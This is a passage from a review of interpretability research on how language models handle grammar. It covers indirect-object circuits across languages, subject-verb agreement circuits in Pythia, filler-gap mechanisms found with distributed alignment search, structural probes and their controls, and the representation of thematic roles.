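Translating a prompt changes all its words but keeps the relations between its participants. For *The Same But Different* (2024), Zhang, Yu and colleagues had the 15 templates and the names translated into Chinese and checked by native speakers. They first compared the two languages within BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model that gives the right name the higher probability on 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones. They measured how often each attention head contributes noticeably in each language. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English past-tense task. Path patching then showed that mostly the same heads perform the same functions in both languages, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one.

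A shared circuit in one multilingual model could result from training on both languages together. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model of identical architecture that was trained on entirely different text. CPM-distilled is less accurate, at 84.5% against GPT-2 small's 99.5%, but its circuit has nearly the same layout. The main difference is that it lacks negative name movers. It has a head that reads directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name.

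Zhang and colleagues conclude that models use the same circuit for the same *syntactic process* in both languages. Their evidence that the circuit is shared is much stronger than their evidence that the process is syntactic. The translated prompts still contain two names, one of them repeated, with the gap at the end, so the unique-name, latest-name and position rules also predict a shared circuit. The extra head in CPM-distilled acts against a name because it is repeated, which fits the unique-name rule particularly well. The past-tense control involves no choice between two names, so the higher correlation for IOI could reflect the handling of repeated names rather than shared grammar. Bare lists such as "Mary, John, John" in both languages would be a more useful control.

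Their past-tense experiment found a more clearly grammatical component. English verbs change form for the past tense and Chinese verbs don't. In Qwen2-0.5B, removing the last few feed-forward (MLP) layers reduced the share of prompts on which the model ranked the right verb first from 58% to 18% in English, but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese. These layers therefore matter where the grammar requires a change of form. For IOI, the equivalent would be a test on two languages that share the pattern of names but differ in how they mark givers and recipients. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) makes a similar comparison for subject-verb agreement, between languages that conjugate their verbs and languages that don't.

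### Different routes to the same rule

Sorting by name order fits a surface strategy, but a grammatical one could also produce it. The position rule depends directly on name order, while the subject rule concerns the last clause, which is the same in both orders. However, a model that follows the subject rule still has to retrieve "Mary" from the opening pair after excluding John, and that retrieval alone could produce the two families. GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, so at the first name it has no information yet about the "and" and second name that follow. It can mark the second name as the later member of a pair, but has no such mark for the first. Any rule that retrieves a name by its place in the pair will therefore need somewhat different signals for the two orders.

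The two families may be one mechanism. Franco and colleagues found that the signals reaching name mover 9.9 point in opposing directions in the two orders. One signal with two values, "avoid the first place" and "avoid the second place", would produce this result, and Wang and colleagues' donor experiments suggest such a signal. The selection of the second "John", where a subject rule would have to operate, looks more stable. In the typical circuit for each order, the same three S-inhibition heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend from the final "to" to that token.

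A model could also apply one grammatical rule in several ways, for instance with separate components for active and passive sentences. He, Wu and colleagues found that models with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy need different numbers of heads for IOI, so the behaviour doesn't determine the mechanism. Sun's argument about stability is more persuasive for addition, where accuracy changed along with the circuit, than for IOI, where GPT-2 small is about equally accurate in both name orders.

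Using a single mechanism across sentence forms does not imply grammar either. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, the tiny model trained only on patterns of names uses the same two heads in the same roles for both name orders, though it has never seen a verb. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) takes the reuse of the IOI heads in the coloured-objects task as a sign that the circuit is highly abstract. That seems right, but a procedure for copying one item and avoiding another can be abstract without involving subjects or recipients. To show that the abstraction is grammatical, researchers would have to find a mechanism that stays the same when the repetition, recency and position of the names all change but the grammatical relation does not. None of the seven versions changes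 all three while keeping John the subject, and neither does the Chinese translation.

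## Interventions on agreement and filler-gap dependencies

Researchers have come closer to such a test with two other parts of English grammar: subject-verb agreement and the dependency between a word such as "who" and the place in the sentence where it belongs. In both cases, the related words can be far apart with misleading words between them, so a model can't get the answer from adjacent words.

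### Agreement across a distractor

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the closest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A noun like "cabinet" that comes between the subject and its verb is called a distractor. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced how models choose the verb in such sentences, using minimal pairs like "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are".

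The two sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Since the distractor stays the same, a rule that matches the verb to the closest noun chooses the same verb both times and gets one sentence wrong. Yao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the right verb the higher probability in both sentences. The closest-noun rule scores 0% on this measure, and so does always choosing the singular. By contrast, five different rules score 100% on the indirect-object templates.

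The researchers tested copies, saved during training, of Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, and of ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410M. Up to step 512 of 143,000, the models always preferred the singular verb, and none scored as high as 2%. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B scored 99.0% and the median Pythia-410M run 96.9%. Both scores then fell slightly, to 94.8% and 91.7% at the end of training. Pythia-1B went from 2 wrong pairs out of 192 to 10. In all 10, the distractor's number is the opposite of the subject's, so the closest noun still has some influence on the verb.

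To find the components responsible, the researchers measured how strongly the model prefers one verb to the other. Call the sentence under study $b$ (the base) and its partner $s$ (the source). $G_b$ is the average of $\log\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}$ on the base sentence, if "is" is the verb that the base calls for. $G_s$ is the same quantity on the source sentence, where it should be negative. For a set of components $C$, they define

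$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G_b-G_{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}}{G_b},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G_b-G_{C\leftarrow s}}{G_b-G_s}$$

$G_{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}$ is the preference after mean ablation of $C$. If it falls to zero, $C$ is 100% necessary. $G_{C\leftarrow s}$ is the preference after patching in $C$'s activity from the source sentence. If patching changes the preference as much as swapping "key" for "keys" does, $C$ is 100% sufficient. The rest of the model stays intact in both measurements, so these percentages aren't comparable with the indirect-object circuit's 87% faithfulness, which was measured with the other heads ablated.

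The mechanism kept changing after the model had learnt the task. For Pythia-1B, the table shows how many neurons at the subject it takes to reach 50% on both measures, and which attention head at the last word matters most. The head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Leading head | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 15.7 | 49% |
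| 5,000 | 83 | 15.7 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 15.7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 13.7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 13.7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 13.7 | 67% |

The ten smaller models needed between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000. Eight ended with between 6 and 58. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, after which their counts jumped, and one finished with 255. The leading head also changed in six of the ten models. Yao and colleagues note that the shrinkage resembles what happens in other tasks when one rule replaces many memorised cases. But accuracy fell slightly over the same period, so a smaller circuit doesn't necessarily mean a better grasp of grammar.

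### Eighteen neurons and a head

For the finished Pythia-1B, the researchers assembled a circuit partly by hand. They started from 21 promising neurons, dropped the three whose removal had the least effect, and kept head 13.7. Ten of the remaining 18 neurons act at the subject. They are active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and non-nouns. Head 13.7 carries this information to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons adjust the scores of the verb forms. Three of those eight shift the scores towards the correct form and five shift them away from it, much as the negative name movers lower the score of "Mary". Ablating the five increases the model's preference for the correct verb by about a quarter.

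Ablating the whole circuit lowers the preference from 3.48 to 0.76, which makes the circuit 78% necessary. Patching it from the partner sentence lowers the preference to −2.29, which makes it 83% sufficient. Using all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, with the same head raises these figures only to 83% and 88%. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the circuit is complete. It leaves out a second, weaker head and the model's first MLP layer, which may be where the model identifies a noun as plural.

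They found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject, then tested it on others.

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause, distractor as object | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause, distractor as subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
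| No distractor | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Natural text from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency also stayed high with unfamiliar subject nouns (82%) and with 36 other verbs (85%). It dropped to 42% when an adverb followed the distractor, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The full model still made verbs agree as reliably as before on those sentences, so it must use components outside the circuit. The researchers suspect that some of the last eight neurons work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, part of the mechanism depends on the word just before the verb, although grammatical agreement depends on the subject.

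A model could pass most of these tests by using the first noun in the sentence instead of the subject. One variation adds an opening phrase, as in "At the office, the guards near the doctor", where the first noun is "office" but the subject is "guards". All six opening phrases contain a singular noun. The model still chose the verb according to the subject, and the circuit's sufficiency was 85%. This rules out the first-noun rule, but the model could still be using the first noun after the comma, or the first noun in the sentence when there is no comma. The natural text doesn't test this rule, because the subject is the second word, after "The", in all 80 Wikipedia examples. A sentence such as "My brother thinks the guards near the doctor" would test it, because no comma comes before "guards" and the rule would therefore select "brother".

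### Fillers and gaps

In "I know who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", even though it comes earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The sentence can end at the gap. If "that" replaces "who", there is no filler, and "liked" needs an object such as "him". English has many constructions with fillers and gaps, and most linguistic theories analyse them alike even though they use different words. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested seven of these constructions to see whether language models also treat them alike.

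| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked + "." | I know that the man liked + "him" |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked + "." | I wonder if the man liked + "him" |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like + "?" | Did the man like + "him" |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked + "was" | The boy and the man liked + "him" |
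| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked + "." | It was clear that the man liked + "the boy" |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked + "was" | That the man liked + "it" |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked + "." | Actually, the man liked + "the boy" |

They used distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues showed can find directions the model doesn't normally use. It looks for a direction in the model's activity that represents a chosen feature, here the presence of a filler. The model's own weights stay fixed, and only the direction changes:

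1. The researcher picks a layer and a word position, and starts from an arbitrary direction.
2. The model processes a pair of sentences, such as "I know that the man liked" (the base) and "I know who the man liked" (the source).
3. The researcher patches the base sentence's activity along the direction with the source sentence's value.
4. An optimisation step adjusts the direction so that the patched model becomes more likely to give the source's answer, "." instead of "him".
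5. After many pairs, the researcher tests the direction on sentences that weren't in the training set.

The measure of success is a log-odds score. If $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the right continuations of the base and the source, $p$ is the model's probability on the base sentence before the patch and $p'$ its probability afterwards, then

$$\text{score}=\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right)$$

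A patch that has no effect scores 0. A patch that changes the odds from 10 to 1 in favor of "him" to 10 to 1 in favor of "." scores $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on six of seven constructions in Pythia models and tested them on the one left out. The directions transferred well to most of the held-out constructions, whereas they should have had little effect if the models handled each construction separately. The effect was weaker for relative clauses and for questions after "know" and "wonder".

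They also tested the directions on two controls where a filler-gap mechanism should have little effect. In the first, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after "The boy that the man liked". This choice involves a similar distance but no link between a filler and its gap. The second uses the same two continuations, "." and "him", but the choice depends on whether the last verb takes an object ("liked" does, "ran" doesn't). A direction that only represented "no object comes next" should have worked at the verb in this control too. In sentences with one clause, transfer to other filler-gap constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position.

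Transfer was uneven in ways that a single rule wouldn't predict. Directions trained on common constructions tended to transfer to others, and rare constructions tended to benefit from directions trained elsewhere, though the first tendency was weak. Relative clauses, the most common of the seven constructions, transferred poorly. Directions trained on sentences with one clause also worked less well on sentences with two, such as "I know who the man said that the woman liked". Their effect dropped at "said" and recovered only towards "liked". The researchers point out that a model processing text from left to right has no evidence before "said" that a second clause is coming. But the dependency is still open at "said", so a fully general mechanism should track it there.

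### The heads behind the transfer

Two sentences can produce similar activity in the residual stream even when different heads produced it. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore patched individual components of Pythia-1B on the same seven constructions. They replaced each component's whole activity, which requires no training. Heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 stood out at the last word in every construction. The pattern was different for sentences about capital cities, where "Paris" or "Rome" determines whether "France" or "Italy" is correct at a similar distance. The same three heads ranked highest on 20 natural sentences with embedded questions.

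Kumon and Yanaka also examined "any" and "ever", which English allows only in certain contexts. For example, "No student liked" can continue with "any", while "The student liked" would normally continue with "some". They compared eight contexts, including negation, questions, conditionals and superlatives. The important heads and layers varied between these contexts, so the method doesn't always find a shared mechanism. The variation is plausible, because the contexts that allow "any" have to do with meaning as well as structure, and linguists disagree about what unites them.

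To check that the three heads matter outside these templates, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activity by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Amplification improved or maintained accuracy on filler-gap sentences, including types that the patching experiments hadn't covered, such as sentences with a missing subject. It also improved subject-verb agreement, but only where a distractor stood between subject and verb. They suggest that the heads serve structural dependencies in general. The agreement study, which used the same model, offers some independent support. It ranked head 7.6 third for agreement at the end of training, although with a score of only 6%, compared with 67% for head 13.7.

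They also found a weakness in distributed alignment search. For each construction, they built a second test set with entirely different words. Whole-component patching gave about the same results on both sets, but the trained directions had much less effect on the second. That set also uses a different sentence template, so either the new words or the new structure could have caused the failure. Either way, a direction can work on new sentences that resemble the training sentences because it relies on features of the training sentences.

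This weakens the 2025 transfer results but doesn't overturn them. Moving from questions to clefts tests a new structure, but the sentences use much the same nouns and verbs, so some of the transfer could depend on shared vocabulary. The evidence from the three heads avoids this problem, but patching a whole head replaces everything the head carries. A head that transmits "there was a question word" in one construction and "there was an extra noun" in another would look shared even though it carried different information in each. Many heads in the indirect-object circuit similarly have several functions.

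### Fifteen languages and a smaller corpus

Testing a direction in a language it wasn't trained on changes nearly all the words. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) did this with fifteen languages and four models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. For example, they trained a direction on agreement in English and tested it in Bulgarian. They studied subject-verb agreement, the choice of "he" or "she" after a name, and filler-gap questions. Not every language has all three. Chinese, for instance, has no grammatical number.

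Because the search optimises a direction to change the output, it could find one that disrupts the model's predictions in general. The researchers checked for this with a random-label control, which kept the contexts, such as "The man beside the car" and "The men beside the car", but scored unrelated words such as "dog" and "run" in place of the verb forms. A direction that represents number shouldn't move the model from one of these words to the other. As a second control, they tested each direction on the other two phenomena. In all four models, transfer between languages was significantly stronger than the effect on either control.

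The random-label control shows that a direction is specific to the right kind of answer. It doesn't show whether the model normally uses the direction, which is what Makelov and colleagues and the method's developers disputed. Training the search itself on random labels would help answer that question by showing how large an effect the search can produce when there is no grammar to find.

Another possibility is that the direction transfers because a multilingual model represents translations similarly. If "man" and its Bulgarian equivalent have similar representations, a direction that works for particular English words would also work for their translations. The multilingual study gives two arguments against this. First, transfer persisted when the researchers scored verb forms that weren't in the training set. Second, transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, at every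 position and for all three phenomena. The study's own figures weaken the second argument, because languages with similar grammar also tend to share more word pieces and more words of common origin, which would also help a direction transfer through translation. Transfer between languages with different scripts is better evidence, since it can't depend on shared spelling.

Agreement and filler-gap sentences also require more syntax than the pronoun sentences. A pronoun sentence such as "James lied because" mentions one person, and the name alone is enough to predict "he". The grammar doesn't require "he", since the sentence could continue with "she" and refer to somebody else.

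In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) changed the amount of training text instead. Their model has the same architecture as GPT-2 small, but its training corpus contains only about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has encountered by age 12. They compared questions, which are common in that corpus, with topicalization ("The student, the teacher liked"), which is very rare. The table gives the average log-odds score at the end of the 100 million words.

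| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Based on earlier results with Pythia models, Desai and Nair treat scores near 0 as no effect and scores above 8 as strong. By that standard, the model represents each construction strongly, and the constructions share much of that representation. The scores rose from about 0.8 after a million words of training to about 3 after ten million, so the shared part isn't simply a product of the architecture. Children seem to grasp such dependencies by about 18 months, from far less language, and the researchers conclude that human learners need additional biases.

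In this study, a network of the same size and shape as GPT-2 small learnt a partly shared representation of a long-distance dependency from a small corpus. If GPT-2 small uses surface cues to complete "John gave a drink to" in the indirect-object task, it is therefore unlikely to do so because a model of its size can't learn anything better. But it may still not use such a representation to choose between Mary and John.

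### How the designs differ

The studies of agreement and filler-gap sentences do three things that the original indirect-object study didn't.

| | Agreement | Filler-gap dependencies | Original indirect-object study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference within a pair | The subject's number | Whether there is a filler | The names, and whether one repeats |
| Tests beyond the original sentences | Relative clauses, opening phrases, natural text | Held-out constructions, other languages | An extra sentence about Mary or John |
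| Controls for grammar | The other two phenomena, in the multilingual study | Agreement, verb type, unrelated words | None |

The first row matters most because patching finds only what differs within a pair, and the paired sentences in the indirect-object study had the same grammar. The sentences in a filler-gap pair differ in structure because "who" creates a gap and "that" doesn't, so patching can detect a component that responds to the gap.

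Agreement pairs fall in between. The two sentences in a pair differ only in number, which is a grammatical feature, but the subject is the second word in both "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A component that marks the second word as the subject would behave identically in both, and patching would miss it. Yao and colleagues therefore explain how the subject's number reaches the verb, but not how head 13.7 finds the subject. The indirect-object circuit has the same gap, since nobody knows why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". For agreement, though, the distractors, relative clauses and opening phrases rule out the most obvious surface explanations, while the indirect-object templates rule out none.

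### Question words and animacy

The filler-gap pairs differ in a word as well as in structure, so the shared mechanism might respond to the word. Five of the seven constructions use "who" as the filler, or "what" when the filler is a thing. A direction that encoded only the presence of an earlier question word would transfer among those five without representing any gap.

Some of the evidence fits a question-word detector. Boguraev and colleagues found stronger transfer between constructions with the same type of filler, at the filler and at the following "the". Topicalization, which has no question word, benefited little from directions trained on other constructions, although rare constructions usually benefit most. The researchers attribute this to its general lack of resemblance to the common constructions, but a question-word detector would produce the same result.

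Question words probably account for only part of the transfer. In the child-scale model, directions trained on questions scored 6.21 on topicalization, nearly two-thirds of the score for directions trained on topicalization itself. But "The student, the teacher liked" contains no question word, and neither does its partner without a filler. A direction that recorded only question words would have the same value in both sentences, so patching along it would change nothing. The three heads in Pythia-1B are also used for clefts and topicalization, where the filler is a phrase such as "the man" or "the kid".

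Punctuation is another possible explanation, which Desai and Nair raise themselves because their correct answers are question marks and full stops. The wider set of constructions makes this explanation less likely, because the next word after a relative clause or a pseudo-cleft is "was", which a mechanism for ending sentences wouldn't favour.

Boguraev and colleagues found that transfer was stronger when training and test sentences matched in animacy (whether the filler refers to a living thing), even within a single construction. In the child-scale model, matching raised the average score by 0.67. Animacy distinguishes "who" from "what" and "the author" from "the book", but English forms the gap in the same way for both, so a purely structural mechanism should be unaffected by it. Neither study found that the mechanism failed altogether on inanimate fillers, as it would if it tracked only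 animate ones. Transfer in the larger models stayed well above both controls when animacy changed. The representation seems to combine the presence of a filler with some information about what the filler is.

A rule that only counts nouns can't reliably identify a filler in sentences without question words. "Actually, the boy the man liked" has one more noun than "Actually, the man liked", but "The boy and the man liked" also has two nouns before its verb, and it still needs an object. The rule would have to recognise that "and" joins the nouns. It would also have to handle "The boy near the man liked", where "near" makes the second noun part of the subject. The seven constructions don't include this last type. Adding it would show whether the three heads respond to a filler or to any noun that the verb hasn't yet accounted for.

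## Reading grammatical structure and participant roles from activations

Researchers can look for grammatical information more directly with a probe than with an intervention. A probe is a small model, often a single linear layer, that they train to predict a grammatical property from a language model's activations while keeping the language model fixed. If the probe predicts the property accurately in new sentences, the activations contain enough information to recover it.

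Probing could fill a gap in the evidence on the indirect-object circuit. Path patching misses anything that both prompts in a pair share, such as the position of the subject. A probe compares words within one sentence, so it doesn't have this limitation. Researchers could train a probe to tell subjects from other nouns and apply it to GPT-2 small's activations at the second "John", though interpreting a success would be harder than running the test.

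### Trees as distances

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", because it is the subject. "Store" stands right next to "was" but is four links away. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the activations of ELMo and BERT, two early language models. Their structural probe learns a matrix $B$ such that

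$$d(w_i,w_j)\approx\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the number of links between two words and $h_i$ is the model's activation vector at word $i$. Joining the words by the shortest total distance then gives a predicted tree. The method worked on ELMo and BERT but not on simpler baselines, which Hewitt and Manning took as evidence that the models represent whole syntax trees.

The companion blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, interprets this more carefully. A probe tests whether the model encodes a property in a form that this particular probe can extract, which is only a proxy for whether the model has learnt the property.

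### Random labels as a check

A probe can also learn too much by itself. If the activations preserve which word is which, a large enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" an article, and it will then score well on parts of speech whatever the language model knows about them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps in all sentences, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to memorise. They define

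$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The check can also change which layer looks better, since linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but 5.4 points more selective on its second.

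*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the check's assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. A random label depends only on which word it belongs to, and the activations encode the word, so some of the control score reflects the language model. The study's probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but the study's other experiments suggested the opposite.

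*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists selectivity as a standard check. But in the indirect-object task, selectivity would miss the main danger, which is that a probe could find the subject by detecting which name is repeated or by using the subject's position in the template. The probe can't find the subject by memorising names, because each name is the giver in some sentences and the recipient in others.

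*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to this kind of shortcut. It assigns one random label to all activations at the same position, so a control probe can succeed only by recovering the position. Within a single indirect-object template, the subject of the last clause is always at the same position. A probe for subjects would therefore do no better than this control, and its accuracy would not be evidence about grammar.

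### Misled by nearby words

Structural probes rely on shortcuts in more varied sentences too. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained them on one layer each of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also trained an extended version, the polar probe, which predicts the direction and type of each link. They used about 11,800 training sentences from online journals, blogs and websites. The researchers then generated 80,000 sentences, varying one feature at a time, and checked whether the predicted tree linked the subject to its verb.

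Word distance had a large effect on the probes' accuracy. Adverbs can separate a subject from its verb without adding another noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Links deep in the tree were also harder to recover in natural text. But in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did best on "the fox protects", the most deeply embedded clause, where subject and verb are adjacent. Word predictability had little effect.

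The polar probe had the most trouble with sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big". It tended to link the verb to both nouns, and its wrong analyses outnumbered its correct ones. It did worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so the verb form seems to have helped it find the subject.

These failures don't show that the models lack the link between subject and verb. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1B chooses the right verb in most sentences of this type. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, which biases the probe towards such links. They add that a linear probe would distort any syntax the model encodes nonlinearly. The probes also performed far better than a baseline that used only word distance, so they recover some structure.

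In "John gave a drink to", however, the subject is right next to its verb. A structural probe that linked "John" to "gave" would be succeeding on the kind of pair its bias favours. It couldn't link "gave" to a recipient in the last clause, because none has appeared there yet.

### Better probe scores, no better grammar

If probes measure the syntax that models use, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical errors. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models, including GPT-2 small. They trained three kinds of syntax probe and compared the probes' scores with the models' accuracy on the BLiMP grammar benchmark.

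None of the three probes predicted overall accuracy. The structural probe accounted for about 5% of the variation between models, which wasn't statistically significant. The probes predicted performance in just one of the benchmark's 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words like "themselves" with the noun they refer to. Even that result may be chance, since a control probe that Agarwal and colleagues trained to recover similarities in word meaning instead of syntax predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

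They also looked at individual sentences from four difficult test sets on agreement and filler-gap dependencies. For each sentence, they recorded whether the structural probe found the relevant link, such as the one from subject to verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical version. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40–60% of the time for most models.

That figure is weaker evidence against probes than it seems, because it depends on how often the model and the probe each succeed. If a model gets 90% of the pairs right and the probe finds the link in half of them, the two can't match on more than 60% of pairs, however closely they are related. A comparison within each model avoids this problem, but its result is also unfavourable to probes. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 test sets had at least five models with significantly better trees on the sentences they got right.

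### The lawyer and the author

Syntax trees don't directly show who gives and who receives. Linguists call these parts in an event thematic roles, and the recipient rule depends on them. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined thematic roles in BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an eight-billion-parameter model.

Denning and colleagues' first experiment starts from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". The passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", changes the construction but keeps the roles, while "The author saved the lawyer" reverses the roles in the same construction. Either person could plausibly save the other, so general knowledge doesn't help identify the roles. For each sentence, they took the activation vector at the final full stop (for BERT, at a special token) and measured its similarity to the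 vector for the original.

In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. The effect was very consistent in GPT-2 small (z = 8.23), where it should hold for 88–98% of comparable sentence sets. Even in Llama 2, where it was least consistent, it should hold for 77–91%. By contrast, the 117 people who rated the sentences for similarity judged the passive to be closer, and this effect was just as clear (z = 9.27).

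Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences these representations more than roles do. The wording may explain part of the result, though, since the passive adds "was" and "by" while the reversed sentence adds no words. Vocabulary clearly affects the representations, because all four models placed "The attorney rescued the writer" further from the original than they placed the passive, even though it has the same construction and roles as the original. Predicting the next word also doesn't obviously require roles to be the most prominent thing in a model's activations at a full stop, so they could still be there in a less prominent form.

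### Twelve ways of giving milk

The second experiment looked for that less prominent form in sentences with the verb "give". Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man", and included versions of each construction with the man and the woman exchanged. They trained a linear classifier to tell from the difference between two sentences' vectors whether the roles were the same or reversed. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, in all 66 combinations, so that a trick based on word order or the presence of "by" would be unlikely to work every time.

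Most accuracies were below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result came from layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with a 95% confidence interval of 59–67%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out, and was at or below chance in nearly 35% of the combinations. The recipient rule depends on roles that hold across constructions, so this is weak support for it at best. It isn't strong evidence against the rule either, because, as Denning and colleagues acknowledge, the roles could be encoded nonlinearly or at other tokens.

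Attention heads gave a much clearer result. For each head in BERT, the researchers trained a classifier on the attention weights between the verb, the two people and the object. The best head reached 79% accuracy, which hardly depended on how much the two constructions differed. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient, and the recipient attended more to the giver than the giver did to the recipient. These patterns held across most constructions, so the head appears to track roles independently of syntax.

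The 79% is probably a slight overestimate, since it comes from the best of 144 heads, but several others also scored well. Denning and colleagues compare it with 70.3% for humans, the share of participants who rated same-role pairs as more similar than reversed pairs. The two figures are different kinds of measure, so the comparison doesn't show that the head is better than people at identifying roles.

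The finding also doesn't carry over to the indirect-object circuit. BERT reads in both directions, so "gave" can attend to the people on either side of it. In GPT-2 small, "gave" can attend only to itself and earlier words. The researchers didn't run this analysis on GPT-2 small or test whether BERT's predictions depend on the head.

### Roles in very small models

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) asked whether roles are already present after ordinary language-model training. They trained four small transformers on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, then tested them with questions about sentences. For example, given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model has to mark the agent, "the dog", as the answer.

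In the frozen condition, the researchers kept the transformer layers as they were after the Wikipedia training and trained only the input token vectors and the output layer that marks the answer. They compared this with the same set-up on untrained transformer layers, and with retraining the whole model. The first three rows of the table give F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer. The last two rows give the change in F1 for one role after the researchers disabled neurons associated with it.

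| Transformer parameters | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen layers | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Whole model retrained | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Agent answers, without "agent" neurons | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time answers, without "time" neurons | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |

Layers trained on Wikipedia scored 12 to 19 points higher than untrained layers. Some of that gain could have come from the input vectors adapting to the questions, so Griffiths and Musolesi ran a stricter test that trained only the output layer and the vector for the separator between question and sentence. The advantage remained statistically significant only in the two largest models.

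It is unclear how much of this is knowledge of roles. The agent comes before the verb in most English sentences, so many of the questions could be answered from word order alone. Denning and colleagues built their own sentences because natural text contains few cases where such shortcuts fail. Griffiths and Musolesi excluded the roughly 9% of examples whose answer appears more than once in the text. The giver's name always appears twice in the indirect-object sentences, so their test leaves out the situation that the circuit handles.

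To find neurons associated with a role, Griffiths and Musolesi looked for patterns of activity that differed between roles and picked the neurons that contributed most to them. Disabling the "time" neurons hurt answers about time in models of every size. Disabling the "agent" neurons hurt the two smaller models but helped the two larger ones. They interpret the reversal to mean that larger models reorganise information about agents, spreading it more widely, and that the original neurons begin to interfere.

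These numbers are noisy. Each comes from a single training run, and scores were low even before the ablation (the largest model's score on agents rose from 9.6% to 24.0%). But the trend for agent neurons recurred over five runs each of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, including GPT-2 small, and did not appear with randomly chosen neurons.

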